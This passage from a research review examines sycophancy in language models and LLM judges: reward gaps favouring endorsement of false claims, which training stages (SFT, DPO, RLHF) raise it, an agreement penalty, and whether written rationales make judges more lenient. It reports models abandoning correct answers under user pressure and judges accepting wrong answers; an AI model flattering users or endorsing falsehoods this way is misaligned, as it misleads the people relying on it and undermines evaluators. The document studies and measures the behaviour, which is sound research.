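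Raters might prefer endorsements for two reasons. They may like a response that seems supportive and spares the user embarrassment, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief and choose the response that matches it. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and do not test it.

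Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a model grade how strongly responses in three public preference datasets agreed with the user. In all three, raters chose the more agreeable response in a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers choose the more helpful response, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators from five countries. The most common result in each dataset was a tie, with both responses graded equally agreeable.

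Much of that preference was harmless, because it was often largest where the user was right. The datasets varied most on invalid moral claims, where the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, so its high figure fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions. The figures are counts of wins, not average log-odds, so they don't determine the sign of the reward gap.

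Replacing human raters with models or written rules, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, removes the raters' bias but can introduce another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The team then trained a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 values that seemed to carry a high risk of sycophancy. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when trained on rubrics that rewarded the opposite of each value. The effect was small even for these high-risk values, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

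### Measured reward gaps

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor endorsement by adding pressure from the user to factual questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and similar collections. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer and adds "but I'm really not sure." In the other, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

For each prompt, the team generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. They scored all the responses with three public reward models trained on human preferences: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses written to support the user scored higher on average than those written for accuracy. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger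 ones did no better.

On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, the reward favored correction, and the theory predicts that optimization will make the model less sycophantic there. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that, according to this result, RLHF can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the bias in the comparisons.

The team then tested the predicted direction by dividing the prompts by the sign of the measured gap, sampling responses from a different model, and keeping the best of N according to the reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. Some of this follows from the mathematics, since selecting for a reward that favors endorsements must produce more of them. The result is still informative because the gap was measured on responses written for that purpose, yet it predicted what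 happened to another model's ordinary responses. The team also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than after supervised training alone. This comparison is looser because it compares two finished models and does not vary the strength of optimization.

The paper acknowledges a weakness in the 30% to 40% figure. The instruction to support the user probably changed the tone of the responses as well as their content, and the team did not control for length or warmth, so some of the gap may be a reward for sounding encouraging. A few prompts also have no false belief to correct, such as one where the user suggests "blue" as the answer to "What is your favorite color?"

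### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They require that training not raise endorsement of false claims above the base policy's level, and among all policies that meet this condition they find the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. Training reaches that policy if the reward for each endorsement of a false claim is reduced by

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

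In the first example, m₁/m₀ is e and β is 2, so the penalty is 0.5. This exactly cancels the endorsements' advantage and returns the rate to 40%. If the reward already favors corrections, the penalty is zero. The penalty is minimal by design, so it leaves the base policy's 40% rate of false endorsements in place.

The derivation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, that developers know which prompts contain a false stance, and that they have a reliable detector for endorsement. Because calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, the paper also offers a single penalty that limits endorsement on average, but it does not test either version.

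Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a rougher penalty on a task close to judging. They asked a model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user really liked or disliked the poem. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted its score from the reward. With best-of-N selection up to N = 32, the original reward made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely, while the corrected reward had the opposite effect.

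Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a reward made of many weighted criteria, one of which was sycophancy. To score it, a grader compared each response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. Each model's weights came from its own rankings, guided by Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Although the constitution discourages sycophancy, Gemma's rankings gave it a positive weight. Qwen's weight was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. When the team penalized sycophancy more heavily, all three models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user liked it. The effect carried over to a kind of text left out of training, though some dependence remained, partly because the grader made mistakes.

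Both teams measured deference to the user's taste, and Papadatos and Freedman used only poems, where no verdict is simply correct. Factual questions are harder for the detector, because it must penalize agreement with wrong claims but not with right ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to remove agreement from five reward models by deleting a single direction in their activations. They could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or introducing some other drawback.

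### From the user's stance to the presented answer

The covariance theorem holds for any bounded behavior, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to shifts in the rater's own state. To apply the theorem to a judge, let x be a question with a presented answer, let y be the rationale and verdict, and let A be 1 if the judge accepts the answer. Sycophancy, as the paper defines it, is then the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, or 1 − TNR.

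Suppose a judge accepts 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and accepting earns 0.5 more reward than rejecting, whether the answer is right or wrong. With β = 2, its TPR rises to 94% and its TNR falls from 60% to 36%. The judge becomes much more lenient, with its signal-detection criterion c dropping from −0.39 to −0.96, but it still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before, with its sensitivity d′ falling from 1.29 to 1.18.

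The tilt would also damage calibration. Likelihood training on rationales rewards a judge for accepting a certain kind of answer 60% of the time if such answers are accepted in 60% of its training texts. The tilt would raise that rate to 80%, even though no more of the answers are right.

Applying this to judges is an inference that Shapira and colleagues do not test. It requires raters to prefer a rationale that endorses a wrong answer to one that rejects it. Shapira and colleagues propose two reasons for rater bias, the wish to be supportive and shared belief, which don't apply equally well here. The wish to be supportive should matter less when the answer comes from another model, because rejecting it embarrasses nobody. Shared belief should matter just as much, because a rater who has missed the error will think the endorsement is right. The resulting bias would be worst for the most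 convincing wrong answers.

Preference training would discourage agreement if raters rewarded fault-finding. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic of computer code, in a way that encouraged fault-finding. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily mark down a critique that missed it. After preference training on these rankings, CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers or ordinary ChatGPT did. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse. CriticGPT's typical fault was excessive criticism. It raised imaginary bugs and trivial complaints more often than human reviewers, though less often than ChatGPT. However, it was only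 asked to find problems, so its results don't show how a judge that could also accept the work would behave.

The inference can also fail if the judge already assigns high probability to the right answer, because training then has few wrong acceptances to amplify. Under strong optimization, it may fail if a rare rejection that identifies the exact error receives a very high reward, like the excellent corrections in the earlier example.

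The theorem also does not imply that a tendency to agree with users generalizes into a tendency to accept the answers a model is asked to judge. It compares responses to the same prompt, under a reward that applies to that prompt, but many judges are general chat models whose preference training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations.

Researchers could check part of this with the paper's method. They would take questions presented with wrong answers, generate equal numbers of accepting and rejecting rationales in a similar style, and compare the scores that public reward models give the two groups. The penalty adds little for judges, because developers need to know which presented answers are wrong to apply it, and with that knowledge they could reward correct verdicts directly.

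## Experiments on where sycophancy enters training

The first large measurement found little sign that preference training amplifies agreement, though in theory it can. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues showed models a short biography of a user and then asked for an opinion. In one item, Mark, a researcher from Seattle, values research on interpreting black-box models and asks whether most of it is on the wrong track. A model counts as sycophantic if it tends to pick the option that matches the biography. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. A base model may just be predicting how Mark would answer his own question. But a later rerun on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy before instruction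 tuning.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, argued that human preferences are partly responsible for sycophancy. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF for 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, though truthfulness also helped and no single feature changed the odds much. The team then wrote replies to users who held one of 266 misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favored the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose truthful replies less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the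 users in the prompts and couldn't look anything up, so persuasive writing could mislead them even without flattering them.

The best-known case outside the laboratory came in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's follow-up report, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), among the works that trace sycophancy to preference training. The episode involved a chat assistant, not a judge, and outsiders can't test OpenAI's diagnosis because they don't have copies of the model from each stage of its training.

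Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimized responses against the Claude 2 preference model. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. During reinforcement learning, two kinds increased, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. To find where sycophancy enters, researchers have to measure the same model after every training stage.

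### A rise after DPO

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, compared training stages of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. They asked it 1,000 questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and challenged each answer with 11 different objections in separate conversations. The objections ranged from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately," and none suggested another answer. All 49 models in the study could answer these questions correctly, so any changed answer went from right to wrong. The checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time, and the one from direct preference optimization (DPO) did so 32% of the time. The last stage, reinforcement learning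 with rule-checked answers, left the rate about the same.

OLMo 3's preference data consisted mostly of two sets of 125,000 pairs. For one set, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. For the other, every preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and every rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, without anyone comparing them, on the theory that a student model can learn from the difference in quality. Training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone raised the rate to only 21%, while training on the Qwen pairs alone raised it more than the full mixture did.

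When the team swapped the labels on the Qwen pairs, so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. This is strong causal evidence because the prompts and responses stayed the same. The swap also cut accuracy on the whole of MMLU to 39%, compared with 58% under the original labels. Part of that drop came from answers that ran past the length limit before naming an option. But this model still answered the 1,000 test questions correctly at first and then kept to its answers.

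Blank and colleagues explain the result through the reward implied by DPO. If one teacher C writes all the preferred responses and another teacher R writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels for a response y is

$$\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

which is high for anything C is much more likely to write than R. The team therefore expected the student's sycophancy to depend on ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the two teachers give up right answers. Qwen3-32B did so 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6% of the time, which gives a log-ratio of about 3.1. The student ended up far more sycophantic than either teacher, so it had learned from the contrast between them and not just copied the better one. Over 15 students trained on different pairs of teachers from three model families, the log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students'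 rates (R² = 0.76).

The more capable teacher was usually also the more sycophantic one, so the log-ratio may partly reflect a gap in ability. When the less capable teacher was more sycophantic, the results were mixed. Qwen3-14B is more accurate than Qwen3-4B but slightly less sycophantic (5.3% against 6.7%), so the log-ratio predicts a slightly more sycophantic student when the 4B model writes the preferred responses. The student's rate was 6.6% in that case and 24.5% when the 14B model wrote them, which fits ability better. With two OLMo 2 models, the smaller was more sycophantic, and the student's rate was higher when the smaller model wrote the preferred responses (17.9%) than when the larger one did (11.9%), as the log-ratio predicts.

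The increase also depended on the training method. SFT on the preferred responses alone raised the rate to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that contrast preferred with rejected responses raised it at least as much as DPO did. A judge trained on pairs of rationales could therefore pick up an unwanted habit from its teachers more strongly than one trained to imitate only the better rationale.

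Reading the preference data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and users corrected a fact in only 11 examples. Anthropic's Sonnet 5, which graded every pair, found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The rise in sycophancy therefore had a different origin from the visible bias toward agreement that Shapira and colleagues describe. Their covariance theorem still holds, because it concerns the reward on the prompts where the behavior occurs, and this dataset had almost no prompts in which a user disputes an answer.

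The effect was also spread across many training pairs. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method flagged as most responsible didn't reduce sycophancy. Training on 10,000 random Qwen pairs raised the rate only to 14%, and matching the released DPO checkpoint took about 75,000.

DPO does not always have this effect. Tülu 3, an open training recipe applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, used preference pairs that a GPT judge selected from many models' responses. The model's rate fell from 11% after SFT to 7% after DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B responses to the same prompts, the rate rose to 27%.

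### Three pipelines, three benchmarks

Yang and colleagues ran a broader set of tests and reached a different conclusion. They measured sycophancy in OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 (a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face) at each released training stage, using three benchmarks. SycEval, the factual benchmark, counts how often a rebuttal turns a right answer to a math or medical question into a wrong one. On the opinion test from Perez and colleagues, 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT scores advice for social sycophancy, such as validating users' feelings or accepting their framing of a dispute. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

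| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
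| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained checkpoint. Preference training raised the score in only four, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that pre-training and SFT establish most sycophancy and that preference training plays a secondary role.

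The 92% figure overstates SFT's share because it is calculated from Tülu 3's full opinion score, and a model with no leaning would score 50%. Measured from 50%, the model had gained 34.8 of its eventual 42.0 points by the end of SFT, or 83%. A high score after SFT also doesn't mean that SFT caused it. On factual rebuttals, all three SFT checkpoints were less sycophantic than their base models. SFT coincided with a big jump in social sycophancy, but the base models often wrote incoherent advice, which makes their scores hard to compare. OLMo 3's largest rise on opinions, 11.7 points, came during reinforcement learning with rule-checked answers, after preference training.

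The team also searched the training data for the source of the sycophancy. They computed the average difference between a model's internal activations when it sided with a user and when it didn't, then measured how strongly each training example pointed in that direction. SFT and preference examples had broadly similar scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets were all for SFT.

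Scores along this direction are weaker evidence than the benchmarks. OLMo 3's top-scoring dataset consists of math word problems about invented people, such as a farmer who weighs his cows to check a news report, so the direction seems to reflect personal detail or tone as well as sycophancy. The scores also poorly predict the effect of preference training. Tülu 3's preferred responses scored higher than the rejected ones, yet the model's factual sycophancy fell after DPO.

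Preference training may also have affected the SFT stage indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models, which had already been through preference training, wrote a sizable part of the SFT data. A student model could inherit sycophancy from them before its own preference training began.

### How far the two studies disagree

Both teams tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints on factual pushback. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy rose 19 points after DPO, while Yang and colleagues found a rise of 3. Much of the gap comes from the wording of the objections. Every rebuttal in the SycEval test, which Yang and colleagues used, includes a specific wrong answer, and some add an invented argument or citation. Blank and colleagues' main result comes from 11 objections that don't include a wrong answer, though the team also tried six that do.

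| Factual pushback | OLMo 3, SFT → DPO | Tülu 3, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no answer named | 12.5% → 31.6% | 11.4% → 7.0% |
| Multiple choice, wrong answer named | 97.5% → 96.7% | 71.4% → 61.2% |
| SycEval, wrong answer named | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |

When the user named a wrong answer in the multiple-choice test, OLMo 3 gave in almost every time after SFT, so DPO had little room to raise the rate. SycEval shows a similar split. OLMo 3's rate on medical questions was already 87% after SFT and fell slightly after DPO, while its rate on math questions rose from 47% to 54%.

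The two teams also chose their questions differently. Blank and colleagues used the same 1,000 questions at every stage, drawn from the 7% of MMLU that all 49 models got right. This makes the stages simple to compare, but the questions are unusually easy, so the rates may differ on harder ones. Yang and colleagues challenged each checkpoint on the questions it had answered correctly. If a checkpoint learns to answer some harder questions, its test set gains lower-confidence answers, and its rate can rise even if it responds to pressure just as before.

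Half of the SycEval rebuttals also came before the question, as a note stating the wrong answer, rather than after the model's reply. Yao and colleagues found that these two settings measure different behaviors. In their tests of 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, every base model already deferred to claims placed before the question, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable. Base models gave up an answer after a bare objection much less often, but this increased with post-training. A test that mixes the two settings will therefore show a lot of sycophancy early in training and less change later.

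All three studies found that Tülu 3 became less likely to give way on factual questions after DPO. Yao and colleagues found that OLMo 2 became more likely to do so at every stage. Both directions that the theory allows therefore occur in real pipelines. Three of the four rises that Yang and colleagues found were in OLMo 3, whose score went up on every benchmark after DPO.

The remaining disagreement is about cause. Yang and colleagues treat preference training as secondary because most of the sycophancy is present before it begins. But they did not retrain any of the models, so they can't tell from their scores what different preference data would have done. Swapping the labels on OLMo 3's Qwen pairs reduced the rate from at least 35% to 0.6%, which is hard to reconcile with a minor role for preference data, at least when the user objects without naming an alternative. However, Blank and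 colleagues tested only factual multiple-choice questions, so their results leave open whether opinion and social sycophancy mostly come from earlier stages.

### Weak knowledge and sensitivity to pressure

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured the same two quantities as Yao and colleagues, the lead and the push, in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They define the truth margin as the right answer's lead over a wrong one before any pressure. They kept only questions on which the model favored the right answer and had produced it at least once in 20 free attempts.

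The wording of the pressure strongly affected how often the models reversed their answers. On average across all the models, a claim from an expert reversed 55% of answers. A user who was very sure of the wrong answer reversed 47%, and one who was very unsure reversed 17%. Telling the model that the user was a professor or a child, without suggesting an answer, reversed fewer than 1%. So the models were responding to the endorsement of a wrong answer, not just to the user's status.

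On matched questions, base models switched 23.3% of the time and their instruction-tuned versions 16.3%. The improvement came from larger truth margins, which grew by a median of 10.75 log units. Under pressure, the tuned models moved 2.67 log units further toward the wrong answer than the base models did, but their larger margins made them less likely to switch. For example, a base model with a margin of 2 switches if pressure reduces the margin by 3. If tuning raises the margin to 12, the model keeps its answer even if pressure reduces the margin by 6. Part of the extra movement reflects the tuned models' wider range of margins. Relative to that range, De Marez and colleagues found no reliable difference in sensitivity.

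In 17 of 23 matched pairs, the tuned version held up better under the kind of pressure that damaged it most. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. These results can't settle the dispute over DPO, because "tuned" here means the end of each developer's whole process, and the team didn't analyze SFT and DPO separately.

Weak knowledge does not explain well why models give up their answers in conversation. Yao and colleagues compared checkpoints on answers held with similar confidence and found that post-trained models gave way to a bare objection more often than their base models. When the user suggested a specific wrong answer in the second turn, OLMo 2 abandoned every answer in the fifth it had held most confidently.

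A model with a larger margin can still be poorly calibrated. The released models in Yao and colleagues' tests gave their preferred option a median probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. This overconfidence makes models resist corrections as well as bad suggestions. De Marez and colleagues warn that methods for reducing overconfidence could therefore make models easier to sway, though they haven't tested this. If the same holds for judges, a judge could become harder to sway and worse calibrated at the same time.

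### Rewarding agreement and measuring calibration

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to make a model sycophantic to see whether its calibration would suffer. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 3,000 trivia questions, and each prompt presented a wrong answer as the user's belief. Agreeing with the wrong answer earned 1 point, contradicting it lost 1 point and hedging earned 0.2. Confident words such as "definitely" could add up to 0.5 points. A control model learned the correct answers to trivia questions through supervised fine-tuning. Sahoo then tested both trained models and the original Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions, using the probability of each model's top option as its confidence.

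The expected calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the model rewarded for agreement. The rewarded model's error did not differ significantly from either of the others (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41). Sahoo also fitted a correction to each model's probabilities, which left an error of 0.042 for the rewarded model and 0.037 for the control. Sahoo interprets the rewarded model's remaining error as lasting damage, but the original model's error after correction was higher, at 0.060.

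The training may not have made the model sycophantic. Sahoo does not report a sycophancy rate after training, and the original model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts. The reward also detected agreement by matching words, so a reply could correct the planted answer and still be rewarded. One prompt suggested "Keanu Reaves" as the painter of *The Dance Class*. The reply "It was Edgar Degas, not Keanu Reaves" would earn the full point, because it contains the planted answer and none of the listed disagreement words, such as "wrong" or "incorrect."

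The experiment makes a severe loss of calibration unlikely after 750 steps of this training, but it provides little evidence about smaller effects. Sahoo estimates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 test questions. The MMLU questions also came without a user's opinion or a proposed answer, whereas a judge's prompt always contains an answer. The test therefore could not detect a model that is calibrated when working alone but overconfident when it has something to agree with.

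## Experiments with and without written rationales

The hypothesis is that the written rationale is the cause, so the obvious test is to compare a model trained to write rationales with an identical model trained without them. Zhu and colleagues did this on 18 tasks, including math problems, science questions and decisions about whether two sentences mean the same thing. None of the tasks involved assessing someone else's answer, but several required a choice between two labels, which is the usual form of a judge's verdict.

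### One model, trained twice

For each task, the team collected 20,000 training examples with known answers and had GPT-3.5 write rationales, keeping only those that reached the right answer. They then trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write the rationale and then the answer, and another copy, with the same training settings, to write only the answer.

Training on rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks, but it raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four sets of math problems and also helped on two sets of science questions. Calibration improved on 12 tasks. The biggest improvements were on the math problems and the harder science questions, where the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.51 after training on answers alone and 0.06 after training on rationales. The untrained model's ECE on the same tasks was about 0.1, whether or not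 it reasoned first.

The simplest form of the hypothesis predicts that a model trained on long, fluent text should end up worse calibrated than one trained on labels. In this experiment, training on labels harmed calibration instead. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, an explanation that reverses the argument about the verdict's small share of the loss. Once a model answers its training questions correctly, training on answers alone can still lower the loss by making the model more confident. With a long rationale, training can also lower the loss by improving the model's predictions of many other tokens, so there is less pressure to inflate confidence in the answer.

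The changes in accuracy and calibration were closely linked across the tasks, with a correlation of 0.97. The line that fits them best is

$$\text{fall in ECE} = 0.75 \times \text{gain in accuracy} + 0.046.$$

If rationales leave accuracy unchanged, the line predicts that ECE will fall by 0.046. Calibration gets worse only if rationales lower accuracy by more than about 6 points, which is why calibration improved on more tasks than accuracy did. The team attributes the link to difficulty, because harder tasks tended to gain more on both measures. The link is also partly arithmetic, because an overconfident model's ECE is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy. If its confidence stays the same, each point of accuracy gained lowers ECE by about a point.

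Rationales lowered accuracy by 9.2 points and raised ECE by 0.032 on one of the tasks that most resemble judging, which was to decide whether two Quora questions ask the same thing. After the team searched for better training settings, the drop in accuracy shrank to 4.7 points and the rise in ECE to 0.004.

These results depend on how the team measured confidence, as the share of ten sampled outputs that gave the most common answer. The model trained on rationales wrote a new rationale in each output, so the measure captured disagreement between different lines of reasoning. If the team had measured confidence after a single rationale, the model would probably have looked much more certain, as Xu's judge did, and the measure would have missed its well-calibrated uncertainty.

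The team also tested what caused the lost accuracy by replacing each rationale with 32 to 55 meaningless tokens on three tasks. Accuracy returned to the level of the model trained on answers alone, so the content of the rationales caused the drop, not their length or format. Hard-to-predict wording could still be what keeps the model from learning the verdict well, because a model quickly learns to predict a fixed run of meaningless tokens, which then adds almost nothing to the training loss.

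The study's tasks didn't give the model an answer to accept or reject, and ECE doesn't measure the direction of a model's mistakes. The study also compared two different models, only one of which reasoned before answering, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between them. Experiments on already trained judges can isolate that effect by changing only what the judge writes before its verdict.

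### Scoring one answer and choosing between two

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, prompted four judges to give either a brief explanation before the verdict or the verdict alone. In one setting, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 9. The team compared using the most likely score (the mode) with using the average of all nine scores weighted by their probabilities (the mean).

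GPT-4o's scores were less spread out when it wrote an explanation before scoring. It scored answers one at a time, on a scale from 0 to 1, on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response. The standard deviation of its scores was 0.039 with an explanation and 0.103 without.

Writing an explanation can remove a useful difference between two answers' scores, as an invented example shows. Suppose a judge that writes no explanation gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The answers tie on the mode, which is 7 for both, but the first ranks higher on the mean, 7.4 to 6.6. If the judge then writes an explanation for each answer and becomes certain of a 7 both times, the answers tie on the mean as well.

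The real judges showed this pattern when they scored answers, but not always when they chose between two answers. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs each judge got right, based on its full probabilities.

| Judge | Scoring each answer alone, with → without explanation | Choosing between two, with → without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 → 88.0 | 88.6 → 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 → 79.3 | 74.2 → 68.6 |
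| Mistral 7B | 63.8 → 72.1 | 63.9 → 59.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6 → 75.2 | 69.7 → 48.8 |

When the judges gave scores and the team used the mean, omitting the explanation helped in 30 of 40 comparisons. When they scored answers one at a time on RewardBench, omitting it added 6.5 points on average with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode, because the mode discards most of the judge's remaining uncertainty. But the three smaller judges did better with an explanation when they chose between two answers. Prometheus 2, whose training included written feedback, did no better than chance without one.

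The subject of the questions can't explain this difference. On RewardBench's reasoning problems, dropping the explanation raised Llama's accuracy from 70.2% to 81.9% when it scored answers singly, but lowered it from 78.3% to 64.6% when it chose between them. Wang and colleagues think that comparing answers is harder for a small judge, so it gains more from reasoning than it loses in information about its uncertainty. GPT-4o needed less help, and the squared error of its probabilities in these comparisons was always lowest without an explanation.

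These results fit with those of Zhu and colleagues better than they first seem to. Wang and colleagues had the judges write one rationale by greedy decoding, then measured the probabilities that followed. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten rationales, which restored the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues did not test whether averaging over many rationales would do the same for judges.

### When longer reasoning helps

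The evidence that rationales help is stronger for models with a built-in reasoning mode. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models as judges of RewardBench pairs, with "thinking" mode on and off, and showed every pair in both orders. With thinking on, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning problems and from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat comparisons. On ordinary chat it rose by only one point, from 95.1%.

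Thinking used about 1.8 times as much computation, while adding seven worked examples to the prompt used about eight times as much and helped less. On safety questions, however, a written rubric without thinking reached 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for thinking without the rubric. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on difficult chat and on safety with or without thinking, so thinking could not make up for its lack of ability.

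The team then gave the 4-billion-parameter judge misleading cues and measured how often its verdict stayed the same. One cue was a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred a particular response, which is close to the pressure that produces sycophancy. With this cue, the judge kept its verdict 91.8% of the time with thinking and 86.6% without. When a teacher model padded the worse response with extra words, the figures were 83.5% and 73.9%. Across six kinds of cue, thinking raised the average from about 85% to 91%. On difficult chat, however, naming the supposed author of a response swayed the judge slightly more often with thinking on.

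This is evidence against the broad claim that judges become more agreeable whenever they write out their reasoning. It doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because Qwen 3 was choosing between two answers, a task in which explanations also helped their smaller judges. The reasoning differed too, since Wang and colleagues asked ordinary chat models for a brief explanation, while Qwen 3 used a mode designed for working through problems.

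Judges are also less consistent when the two answers are close in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a test built from 650 questions with six answers each. It needs no human labels because it checks each judge only against itself. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and a pair counts as inconsistent if swapping the order changes the judge's preference. In the easy set, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, was inconsistent on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones.

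The team normally asked for an explanation before the verdict. When they told judges not to explain, most became less consistent on the easy set. The results on the hard set depended on the judge. Qwen3-30B became 52% worse, but DeepSeek-V3 stayed as consistent or became slightly more so. Explaining seems to help a judge notice a clear difference, and it seems to help a weak judge on close calls too. A strong judge may gain little from explaining a preference between two almost equally good answers.

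SAGE also provides a rare comparison between trained judges and the models they started from. Prometheus 2 was inconsistent on 59% of hard pairs, compared with 77% for the Mistral model it was built on. JudgeLRM-3B, another trained judge, did worse than its base model, at 76% compared with 69%. The gain for Prometheus 2 counts against the idea that training on written feedback generally ruins judgment, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the scores that came with it.

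Consistency is also a weak test for agreement bias. A judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect SAGE score, just as a judge that accepted every answer would never change its verdict under pressure.

### Whether the rationale drives the verdict

Writing a rationale could help a judge work out the answer, or it could only justify a verdict that the judge would have reached anyway. Zhu and colleagues examined 100 questions that the model trained on rationales got wrong and the model trained on answers got right. In 75 cases the reasoning was illogical or missed the point, in 23 it only restated the question, and in 2 the answer contradicted the rationale.

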